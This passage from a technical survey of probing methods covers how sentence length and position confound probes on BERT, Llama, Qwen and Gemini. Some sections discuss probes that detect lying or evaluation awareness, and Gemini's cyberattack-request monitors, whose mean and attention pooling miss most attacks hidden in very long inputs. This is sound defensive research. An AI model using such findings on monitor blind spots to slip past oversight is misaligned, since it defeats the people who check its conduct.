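The same method works for the position of "bat". The researcher shuffles the labels "animal" and "sporting" among sentences that have "bat" in the same position, then trains a new probe on the shuffled labels. In the earlier example, position still allows an accuracy of 80%, but nothing else in the vector helps. If the new probe gets close to 80% on shuffled test labels, the vectors contain position in a form that this type of probe can use. If it stays close to 50%, position is an unlikely explanation for the original probe's 85%.

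This control tests whether a probe can extract position from a given layer, which the position-only baseline can't show because it gets the position directly. Luo and colleagues found that position is easiest to recover from BERT's lowest layers, which suggests that the control score would often be highest there. A low control score is informative only if there are enough training sentences, because a probe with hundreds of weights can otherwise fit the random part of the labels and miss the position rule. Repeating the shuffle several times shows how much the score varies by chance.

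In a second experiment, Merzouk and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the number of tokens left at every point in an answer. They also trained two control probes, one on targets shuffled across a batch of answers and one on targets shuffled within each answer, and scored both against the true targets. The controls' average errors were 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe and 70.2 for a constant guess.

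Shuffling within an answer preserves its length but makes each token's position uninformative. The control probe learned to predict each answer's average remaining count, which is the best it could do. The answer's approximate length therefore explains very little of the real probe's success.

A token's position in the answer could explain much more, because the remaining length is the total length minus the number of tokens already written. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with a countdown that started from the probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token. The countdown's average error was 44.0 tokens, compared with 36.6 for the probe over three training runs. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions, the two errors were practically equal, at 123.3 and 123.6. Using the vectors within an answer therefore improves on the countdown for only some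 kinds of text.

### Test items that a shortcut can solve

A model with random weights can score close to a trained one if the test set allows a shortcut. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found this in many of 17 widely used datasets. In edge probing, a probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of text and predicts, for example, a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same person. Many test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label. Memorizing those labels was enough to solve 97% of the part-of-speech test items from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated news text.

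Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the test items that a probe could solve by memorization. On the Penn Treebank, a small neural network probe had scored about 97% with the trained BERT and 83% with the random one. On the remaining items, it scored 84% and 49%, so the gap grew from 14 to 35 points. The gap was smaller on the original test set because the probe could still use the random model's vectors to recognize words it had seen in training.

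In a few datasets, removing repeated items changed little. On the filtered Penn Treebank data, a linear probe for whether two words depend on each other grammatically scored 64.5% with the trained BERT and 63.1% with the random one. This may be partly because the linear probe was too simple, since the small network scored 86.7% with the trained BERT and 80.1% with the random one.

This study concerned memorized words, but the same filter works for other shortcuts, such as sentence length. In the "bat" example, it would keep only the 400 sentences that the position rule gets wrong. Comparing a trained and a random model on those sentences is more informative than comparing them on all 2,000, because a probe could use position in both models. But the filter selects unusual sentences, so the probe's score on them does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary text.

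### Splitting the data by length

Random splits put sentences of similar lengths in the training and test sets, so they can't show whether a probe works at other lengths. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set, so every test sentence was longer than any in training. They also tested on new sentences from other books. Two of their seven tasks probed BERT's sentence vectors, one to identify which word from a fixed list a sentence contains and the other to detect whether two neighbouring words had switched places.

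The results are error reductions, the share of a random baseline's errors that the probe avoids:

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | New books |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying a word | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.279 |
| Detecting a switch | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.450 |

With a baseline of 50%, the figures for detecting a switch correspond to accuracies of about 90, 85 and 73%. Longer sentences reduced accuracy modestly on this task, and new books reduced it much more. A probe can therefore do well on a length split and still do badly on new text, because books differ in more than sentence length. For identifying a word, the length split cut the score by more than half, to close to the score for new books. The length split gave a more optimistic result than new data in five of the seven tasks.

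A probe may score lower on long sentences because it relied on length, or because its boundary is in the wrong place for their vectors. Long sentences may also be harder for any probe. In the word task, for example, a longer sentence contains more words that could make the right one harder to detect. But difficulty need not increase steadily with length. In Miaschi and colleagues' results, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.47 for sentences under 10 tokens, 0.66 for those of 10 to 30, and 0.56 for longer ones.

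To separate difficulty from poor transfer, a researcher can train one probe on short sentences and another on long ones, with equal amounts of data, and test both on new sentences of each kind. Suppose the accuracies are as follows:

| Training sentences | Short test sentences | Long test sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short | 90% | 72% |
| Long | 74% | 88% |

The probe trained on long sentences scores 88% on them, so long sentences are barely harder than short ones. The probe trained on short sentences drops 18 points on long ones, to 72%, mainly because what it learned does not transfer. If both probes had scored 72% on long sentences, difficulty would be the better explanation for the drop.

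A length split can also miss that a probe relies on position. If the animal "bat" tends to be the second word in both short and long sentences, a probe that uses position will do well on both. A position split tests for this, for example by training the probe on sentences where "bat" is one of the first five words and testing it on sentences where "bat" comes later. Each sense must be equally common in both groups, or the difference in frequency will affect the score.

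### Matching and padding

If these checks suggest that the probe relies on length or position, the next step is to remove the difference between the senses and see how much of the probe's score remains. Matching the senses on length and position leaves a position-only baseline at 50%, but it doesn't balance other differences between them.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an example of differences that can remain after matching. Devbunova tested whether a probe on Llama 3.1 8B can distinguish prompts that test the model from ordinary user requests. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and selected the same number of requests in each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

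Matching on length meant that the probe could no longer use it to distinguish the two groups, but they still differed in format, and the probe relied on that. When Devbunova had the ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, compared with none of the originals. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats made this mistake only 7.2% of the time.

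Padding keeps all the examples and adds neutral text to the shorter ones. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used it to check a measure of whether a model is lying. The measure starts from a table of the vectors for all tokens in an input and breaks it down into independent patterns, whose strengths are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. It then calculates the share that lies outside the eight strongest:

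1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Nyoma averages this share over layers. Longer inputs tend to raise it, which is a problem because the prompts that made models lie contained an extra role-play instruction and were longer than the honest ones. In a test with 20 facts about geography and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Nyoma put repetitions of "Note:" before the honest prompts until the lengths were equal:

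| Honest prompts | Honest value | Lying value | Ratio | Lie has the higher value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 | 20 of 20 |
| Padded | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 | 20 of 20 |

Padding closed about a quarter of the gap, and the measure still separated all lies from all honest answers (AUROC 1.0), so prompt length can't be the whole explanation. But 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, and "Note:" repeated many times is less varied than ordinary text, so it may raise the measure less than a normal prompt of the same length. The padded prompts also lacked the role-play instruction, so the wording of the prompts remains a possible explanation.

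Padding caused more problems in another test, where Nyoma trained a probe for lying on one model and applied it to another. Transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still worked after padding, with AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90, but AUROC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranked almost all lies below honest answers, so the padding did more than remove a cue. Phi-3's vectors were unusually sensitive to the added text, and Nyoma leaves open whether length or the padding itself was responsible.

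If only one class gets padding, a trained probe can also learn to recognize the padding. Adding some text to every example and varying only the amount is safer, with the wordings balanced across labels like the filler in a crossed design. The special padding tokens that software adds to batch inputs don't help, because the model normally ignores them.

### Removing length or position from the vectors

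Residualizing leaves the text unchanged and subtracts what length predicts from the vectors. For each number h in the vector, the researcher fits a line to the training data and calculates

h′ = h − (a + c × length)

where a and c describe the line. A new probe then gets h′ instead of h. Di Cicco did this for all 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B's vectors and repeated it for 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Each time, the lines came from the training tasks alone, so no information from the test tasks leaked into the adjustment.

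The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, still well above the 0.657 for prompt length alone. Most of the information that predicts working code is therefore not a linear effect of prompt length. However, the adjustment removes only linear relations. If a vector changes sharply between the first and second word and hardly at all afterwards, a linear fit to position will leave much of that change in place. Subtracting the average vector at each position works better for position. The researcher can then train a flexible classifier to predict length or position from the adjusted vectors, to see how much information remains.

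Subtracting the average at each position can also remove information about sense. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for every animal "bat" and −1 for every sporting one. With the counts from the earlier example, its average is +0.5 when "bat" is second and −0.75 elsewhere. Subtracting these averages reduces the average difference between the senses from 2 to 1.25, even though position never affected this number. Giving both senses equal weight when calculating the average at each position avoids this loss, because both averages are then zero. This weighting uses the sense labels, so the averages must come from the training sentences.

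One can also residualize a single score. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether the number of hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicts whether a model's answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B answered 500 mathematics problems eight times each. The count had an AUROC of 0.807 for distinguishing right from wrong answers. After Althoubi removed the linear effect of answer length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

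A length-only baseline would already have raised doubts. On the same problems, answer length alone had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in the eight models that Althoubi tested. Length is also less reliable on other benchmarks, where its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower, depending on the model.

The result also depends on how one adjusts for length. When Althoubi divided the number of hedging words by answer length instead of residualizing, the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611, which is still above 0.5. Division gives the rate of hedging, which can itself vary with answer length. Residualizing shows whether an answer contains more hedging than others of its length. Both results support Althoubi's conclusion that the count is mostly a measure of length, but only the residualized result suggests that it measures nothing else.

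### When length is part of the signal

Any adjustment for length removes part of a property's real effect if the property itself makes a text longer. For example, a model may write longer answers to hard problems and hedge more because it is less likely to be right. Removing length then also removes information about difficulty, so the fall from 0.807 to 0.474 does not prove that hedging and uncertainty are unrelated. The same problem arises in probing for word sense when the words that lengthen a sentence also determine which sense is meant.

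Whether a probe can use length depends on its purpose. A detector of wrong answers can use length like any other clue, provided that length has the same relation to errors wherever the detector will be used. But a claim that vectors represent a word's sense requires evidence that length and position can't explain.

Reporting scores both with and without an adjustment for length lets readers judge how much a result depends on it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) does this for a measure that sums a value over every token, and so depends on answer length. The paper treats length as a legitimate clue because the method has no prior information about which model writes longer answers. Removing the effect of length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01 in all comparisons but one, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

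When the two scores differ widely, they do not show which is closer to the truth. Changing the data is a better way to find out than adjusting the results afterwards. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) takes this approach with a model trained to write in a shorter, plainer style. The new model included required investment warnings about 22 percentage points less often than the original. When Han assigned both models the same response lengths, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points for responses of 400 characters or more, and no gap was detectable at 200 characters or fewer.

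Shorter answers seem to account for most of the missing warnings. Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of responses, so the measurements need repeating. Still, with this design, no one has to guess how warnings would vary with length.

Crossed designs for word sense vary length and position independently of the sense label. A researcher can also hold length fixed and change the information the context gives about the sense, for example by comparing "The bat was old and slept in a cave" with "The bat was old and stayed in a house". Both sentences have nine words, with "bat" second, so if a probe on BERT recognizes the animal better in one of them, length and position can't explain the difference.

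## Comparing layers and tasks when the spans differ in length

Length can also distort comparisons between tasks. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight language tasks and ranked the tasks by the layers of BERT where most of the probes' improvement occurred. The ranking resembled the order of steps in older language software, which first identified parts of speech, then parsed the grammar, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked expressions that refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents these steps in identifiable layers. But the tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are, which alone could produce part of the order.

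### The expected-layer score

Tenney and colleagues used cumulative probes. The probe for layer ℓ gets a weighted average of the vectors from the input up to layer ℓ, and learns the weights during training. If S(ℓ) is its score, layer ℓ has added S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1). The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

E = Σ ℓ × [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / [S(L) − S(0)]

The sum runs from layer 1 to the last layer, L. Here are invented scores for a model with four layers:

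| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 50 | 60 | 75 | 78 | 80 |
| Gain | | 10 | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 30 = 1.9. The score is highest at layer 4, but most of the improvement happens in the first two layers. Tenney and colleagues point out that this isn't a true expectation, because they measure performance with F1, which is not an average over examples.

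The expected layer is unstable when the total gain is small. Suppose a task gains one point at layer 1 and one at layer 2, so its expected layer is 1.5. If chance adds half a point at layer 12, the expected layer jumps to (1 + 2 + 6) / 2.5 = 3.6. Tasks that a probe can almost solve from the input vectors are the most affected, so papers should report the total gain alongside the expected layer.

Other studies summarize layers differently. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trains a separate probe on each layer and weights the layer numbers by accuracy. If the five scores in the table came from separate probes, this average would be 2.2, close to the middle layer, because even a layer at chance level gets a large weight. Tikhomirova and Wulff first subtract the worst layer's score, which would give 2.8. The same five scores can give 1.9, 2.2 or 2.8, so researchers can't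 compare "average layers" from two papers without checking the formula.

### Span length is not sentence length

Slobodkin and colleagues object that this ranking ignores span length, which runs from the first token a prediction concerns to the last. In dependency parsing, for example, a probe labels the grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb:

- The **bat** **slept** in a cave near the old mill.
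- The **bat** that the farmer found **slept**.

The first sentence has ten words and a span length of 1, while the second has seven words and a span length of 5. Matching two tasks on sentence length therefore does not ensure that their spans are equally long.

Slobodkin and colleagues probed the base version of BERT on seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. Besides dependency parsing, these were:

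- labelling phrases, for instance as noun phrases
- recognizing names of people, places and so on (named-entity recognition)
- labelling semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom
- linking expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference)
- classifying the relation between two things, such as cause and effect
- judging properties of a participant, such as whether it acted deliberately

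They sorted the test examples by span length into bins three tokens wide, with all spans of nine or more tokens in the last bin, and calculated an expected layer for each task and bin. They could then work out each task's expected layer for a dataset with a different mix of span lengths.

Changing the span lengths can reverse the order of two tasks. Dependency parsing comes before named-entity recognition in the pipeline, but it comes after if every dependency has a span length of nine or more and every name has a span length of three to five. Slobodkin and colleagues also reversed the order of semantic role labelling and phrase labelling. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

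Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so most rankings could not occur. Still, the number that could occur implies a good deal of instability. The tasks form 21 pairs, and if only seven pairs could switch places, there would be at most 2⁷ = 128 rankings. At least eight pairs must therefore be able to switch.

The 196 rankings show what is possible, not how often researchers would get the wrong order in practice. A dataset in which every dependency spans nine or more tokens would be very unlike ordinary text, where most dependencies link nearby words. But smaller differences in length are enough to reverse the order of tasks that are close to each other.

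### How the mix of lengths reverses an order

Suppose that task A has an expected layer of 3 on short spans and 6 on long ones, while task B has 4 and 7. A comes one layer earlier than B in both bins. But 80% of A's examples have long spans, compared with 20% of B's:

| Task | Short spans | Long spans | Share of long spans | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 6 | 80% | 5.4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 20% | 4.6 |
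| B with A's mix | 4 | 7 | 80% | 6.4 |

On average, A seems to come 0.8 layers later than B. If B had the same mix of lengths as A, its average would be 6.4, and A would again come one layer earlier. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every group reverses when one combines the groups.

In this example, long spans raise the expected layer by three, while the tasks differ by only one. The order of the tasks therefore reverses whenever A's share of long spans is more than about 33 percentage points higher than B's. If the tasks differed by four layers, no mix of span lengths could reverse their order. Even without a control for length, a large difference between tasks is more trustworthy than a small one.

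Averaging the two bins simplifies the actual score, because a bin counts for more if the probe gains more in it. When the score is accuracy, the expected layer for the whole dataset is

E = (p₁G₁E₁ + p₂G₂E₂) / (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂)

where p is a bin's share of the examples, G its total gain from layer 0 to the last layer, and E its expected layer. Suppose that both tasks gain 10 points on short spans and 30 on long ones. A's expected layer is then 5.8 and B's is 5.3. The order is still the wrong way round, but the difference has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.5. With F1 even this formula is only approximate, so researchers should recalculate the score on resampled examples instead of averaging the bins.

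### The direct effect and results for each bin

Slobodkin and colleagues propose two ways to take span length into account. The first is the natural direct effect, a measure from causal analysis. It shows how much the expected layer would change if one switched from task A to task B but kept A's mix of span lengths:

NDE(A → B) = Σ P(m | A) × [E(B, m) − E(A, m)]

The sum runs over the bins m. P(m | A) is the share of A's examples in bin m, and E(A, m) and E(B, m) are the two tasks' expected layers in that bin. In the example, the direct effect is 0.2 × (4 − 3) + 0.8 × (7 − 6) = 1. The observed difference is 4.6 − 5.4 = −0.8, and the change in the mix accounts for the remaining −1.8.

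The second option is to plot the expected layer of every task in every bin. The direct effect suits a comparison of two tasks that needs a single number. The plot is better for comparing several tasks, or tasks whose order changes with length. Suppose B comes one layer later than A on short spans and one layer earlier on long ones. The direct effect is −0.6 if 80% of the spans are long and +0.6 if 20% are. Both numbers are correct, but neither shows that the order reverses with length. It therefore makes sense to look at the plot first and calculate a direct effect only if the bins roughly agree.

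Both methods need enough examples of each task in each bin. Names of ten or more tokens are rare, so comparing them with long dependencies may depend on a few unusual names. The last bin also has no upper limit, so the tasks may still differ in length within it. For example, two expressions that refer to the same person can be forty tokens apart, but few dependencies are that long.

The bins also apply only to the test examples. Each probe was trained on the ordinary mix of lengths, and if long spans were rare in that mix, the probe may do badly on them for that reason. Training a probe on equal numbers of examples from each bin would show whether this matters.

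### What is left of the pipeline

Slobodkin and colleagues reaffirm the measurements behind the pipeline but dispute their interpretation. On the original datasets, information about coreference becomes available later than information about parts of speech. The distance between the expressions could be the reason, so the measurements do not show that BERT processes coreference later because it is a more abstract task.

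Distance is arguably part of the coreference task, since expressions that refer to the same thing are often far apart. The uncorrected ranking is the right one for showing where BERT makes information available on ordinary text, but it doesn't show whether the kind of task determines the layer. Tenney and colleagues were cautious on this point, and they discuss examples that shallow shortcuts can solve in low layers, as well as names that need little context to recognize.

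Span length is also an imperfect measure because two predictions with equal spans can need very different amounts of context. The name "Washington" has a span of one word, but a verb six words away may determine whether it refers to a person or a city. The problem is even greater for word sense, where the prediction concerns only the target word and the span length hardly varies. For that task, it would be more useful to bin examples by the distance between the target and the cue to its sense.

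Evidence from other models partly supports the pipeline. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, but with information spread over more layers than the peaks suggest. Even for English BERT, some early studies found that the lower layers were best for part-of-speech tagging, while others found that the middle layers were, according to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020).

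The choice of score can also reverse an order, even when spans are equal in length. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, compared words used as their most common part of speech with words used as a less common one, such as "bat" as a verb. They expected the unusual uses to need deeper layers. Averaged over BERT models for seven languages, the probe's accuracy did peak later for unusual uses, at layer 6.1 compared with 3.6 for common ones. But the largest gain over the previous layer came earlier for unusual uses, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1. Each prediction concerns a single word, so span length cannot explain the reversal.

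In a second pair of tasks, the probe had to find either a word's parent (the word it depends on) or its grandparent (the parent's own parent). For this pair, the expected order did appear when Kunz and Kuhlmann compared how much of the total gain came from the first few layers. However, a word's grandparent tends to be further away than its parent, so this is also the pair in which distance could explain the order. The results for both pairs differed considerably between languages.

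### Depth and other possible mediators

Tasks may differ in grammatical depth as well as span length. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied probes that reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which. They trained the probes on ordinary English web text, using vectors from layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The probes found fewer of the correct links when the two words were far apart or when the link was deep in the sentence's grammatical tree. The predictability of the words made little difference.

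To separate distance from depth, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated sentences. Adverbs increased the distance between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For depth, they used sentences like these:

- The cat that the **fox chases** moves.
- The mouse that the cat that the **fox protects** chases moves.

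The subject and verb in bold are always next to each other, but in the second sentence they are one level deeper. Accuracy fell as depth increased, so the distance between the two words cannot be the only cause. But the second sentence also has eleven words instead of seven, and "fox" is the eighth word instead of the fifth. Adding filler words to the start of the shallower sentence would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to these differences in length and position.

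The probes used only one layer, so these results don't show whether deeper links emerge in higher layers. To find out, researchers would have to calculate the expected layer for each combination of depth and span length. The answer also matters for the direct effect, because long dependencies are often deep. If depth influences the expected layer, comparing tasks at equal span lengths can mix the effect of depth with the effect of the task.

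Other differences between tasks, such as the number of labels or the share of examples that a probe can solve from the word alone, may have similar effects. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites evidence that the distribution of grammatical features across GPT-2's layers varies with sentence complexity. It also describes 2022 work by Niu and colleagues that attributes some reported layer effects to position and training dynamics. No study can hold all of these fixed, but a researcher can choose tasks that differ in fewer respects. For example, two tasks that label the same pairs of words have the same spans, depths and sentences.

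### Parts of a sentence and the order in which they emerge

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected layer to parts of a single task, which removes many of the differences between datasets. It uses 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia to compare the layers at which BERT's vectors reveal the structure inside phrases, such as "a major stir", and the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the structure inside phrases had a lower expected layer. In GPT-2, the two emerged at about the same depth.

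The study reports no control for the distance between words, which could matter in "The concert caused a major stir", where the links inside the two phrases span 1.3 words on average and the links to the main verb span 2. But in "The match ended in a goalless draw", the links inside the phrases are the longer ones, averaging 1.75 words, while "ended" is right next to both "match" and "in". The main verb's links had the highest expected layer in sentences of this type too. If the example is typical, distance alone can't explain that result, and sorting the links by length would be an easy way to check.

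*Derivational Probing* also connects the expected layer to behaviour, which is necessary to support a claim about processing. BERT had to give a higher probability to sentences in which the verb agrees with its subject, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". The main verb's links emerged unusually early when the base version failed and unusually late when the large version failed. The study infers that there is an optimal range of layers for forming these links. But the evidence is thin, because the two models failed in only 16 and 17 of 1,000 cases, and the deviations went in opposite directions.

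### Layer comparisons in current models

Few studies have directly tested the pipeline in current models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on language models' knowledge of grammar and found that BERT accounted for 30% of the results. Almost no studies of left-to-right models relied on probing alone. Because 62% of the articles covered only one type of grammatical phenomenon, comparing phenomena often means combining studies with different sentences and different mixes of span lengths.

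Some newer comparisons avoid the problem by using spans of the same length for each task. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed single words in 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, for their dictionary form and their inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes identified the dictionary form best in the early layers, while accuracy for inflection in English stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 across all layers. This result is weak evidence about a pipeline, though, because the input vector already identifies the word, and neither task requires a model to combine distant words.

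Comparing layers within one task is also safer than comparing tasks, since every layer gets the same examples. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that intermediate layers do better than the last one in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on a multilingual benchmark. Differences in length between tasks cannot favor one layer here. The best layer may still depend on text length, so a recommendation such as "use the layer at 60% of the model's depth" needs testing on texts like those in the planned study.

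*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) examines how DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, encodes grammar and meaning. The study compared pairs of sentences rather than training probes. About 2,000 pairs had the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Other pairs were paraphrases. For each layer, Acevedo and colleagues measured whether sentences close to each other had partners that were also close to each other, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

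When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens, pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in early layers and high in the central ones. They see this as partial confirmation of the pipeline, with meaning clearest in the middle layers and grammar present across a wider range of layers.

Acevedo and colleagues controlled the number of vectors. They represented the paraphrases by only three tokens because some sentences were that short, but using six tokens for the longer ones gave essentially the same results. Sentence length is still a possible confound, though. Two sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech have the same number of words, with each part of speech in the same position, while paraphrases often differ in both respects. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" has six words, and its paraphrase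 "The rules must be followed with care" has seven. Some of the early similarity that Acevedo and colleagues attribute to grammar could therefore come from equal length and position.

Their control partly rules this out. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammar and removed this average direction from each sentence's vector, which greatly reduced the similarity. Removing the average for a different, randomly chosen grammatical pattern had a smaller effect in the first and last layers. But a different pattern can also have a different length. Choosing a pattern with the same number of words would separate the two explanations, as would adding a third set of pairs that match in length but share neither grammar nor meaning.

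## Probes that must work on long inputs

Most of the probes compared so far use the vectors of only one or a few words. Many probes on current models instead have to classify a whole passage, for example by whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. These probes have to combine hundreds or thousands of token vectors into one score (pooling), and a pooling rule that works on short passages can fail on long ones.

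### Mean, attention and maximum pooling

A probe could read only the last token, which in a left-to-right model can draw on everything before it. But one vector has room for only part of the text's content, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that pooling can recover information that no single position retains. In the simplest case, the probe computes a score s = w · h + b for each of the n tokens and then pools the scores. Mean pooling takes their average:

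S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

Suppose 10 tokens reveal the attack and score 1, while all others score 0. The mean score is 10/20 = 0.5 in a passage of 20 tokens but 10/2,000 = 0.005 in a passage of 2,000 tokens, although both contain the same evidence. With a threshold of 0.25, the probe would catch the attack in passages of up to 40 tokens and miss it in longer ones.

Lowering the threshold for long passages only partly solves this, because ordinary tokens do not all score 0. If their scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their average is 0.22 for 20 tokens and 0.022 for 2,000. The signal falls from 2.2 standard deviations to 0.22, which is too small for any threshold to separate it reliably from the noise.

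Attention pooling gives each token a weight that depends on its vector:

S = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_n s_n, with a_j = exp(q · h_j) / (exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · h_n))

The probe learns q, which determines which tokens get high weights. If q · h is 5 higher for the ten revealing tokens than for the rest, each revealing token gets exp(5) ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. Diluting their signal then takes a longer input, but a long enough input still does it.

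Maximum pooling takes the highest score:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_n)

The ten revealing tokens now give a score of 1 at any length. But each additional token is another chance for an ordinary token to score high by accident. If this happens with probability p for each token, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm in a harmless passage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 0.01%:

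| Tokens in the passage | Score with mean pooling | Score with attention pooling | False alarms with maximum pooling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.43 | 18% |
| 900,000 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | almost 100% |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, 2024) proved that dilution is unavoidable with attention weights of this kind. If the largest and smallest values of q · h among n tokens differ by at most δ, no token's weight can exceed exp(δ)/n, which goes to zero as n grows. They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item in these sets, but its weights spread out as the sets got larger. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for one of n tokens to keep half the weight, its q · h has to be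 about ln(n) higher than the others'. That is 7.6 for 2,000 tokens and 13.7 for 900,000.

The proof also applies to attention inside the language model if that attention spans the whole input. A long input can therefore change the token vectors before the probe pools them.

### Gemini probes trained on short requests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested these pooling rules at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and the study's short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long test prompts, the researchers added whole code repositories to a request, bringing the harmless prompts to more than 900,000 tokens on average. They made the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful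 request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

Apart from the mean-pooled linear probe, the probes first pass each vector through a small network. They also have several heads, each with its own learned weights, and add up the heads' results. One of the new designs applies attention pooling within a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the passage, and takes the highest result. These are the error rates in percent:

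| Pooling | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Maximum over windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

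False alarms here are flags on ordinary requests unrelated to cybersecurity. Mean and attention pooling missed most long attacks and raised almost no false alarms, as one would expect if dilution pushed nearly every score below the threshold. (The error rates that Kramár and colleagues report contradict one passage in their paper, which says attention pooling raises too many alarms on long inputs.) Maximum pooling raised too many false alarms. With 20 heads, it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, perhaps because each head adds its own highest score to the total.

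The windowed probe kept both kinds of error low on long prompts, even though it was not trained on any. The vectors near the harmful request must therefore still have contained usable evidence, so most of the drop in performance with mean and attention pooling comes from the pooling rule rather than from changes in the vectors.

The added text was all code, so it changed the inputs' content as well as their length. Some repositories may contain material that resembles an attack, which would raise the maximum regardless of the number of tokens. Testing the same request with different amounts of code from the same repositories would help separate the effects of length and content. The long-trained attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks and 9.4% of short ones, but the long attacks also used different requests, so this doesn't show that length made attacks easier to detect.

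Kramár and colleagues also trained on long prompts for comparison, which was 22 times as expensive. With up to a million tokens per prompt, the vectors did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a system that kept moving data in and out. The windowed probe achieved much of the same benefit. Its weighted average error rate across the study was 2.6%, compared with 2.4% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 3.5% for the one trained on short prompts.

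### Reading the last token at unfamiliar lengths

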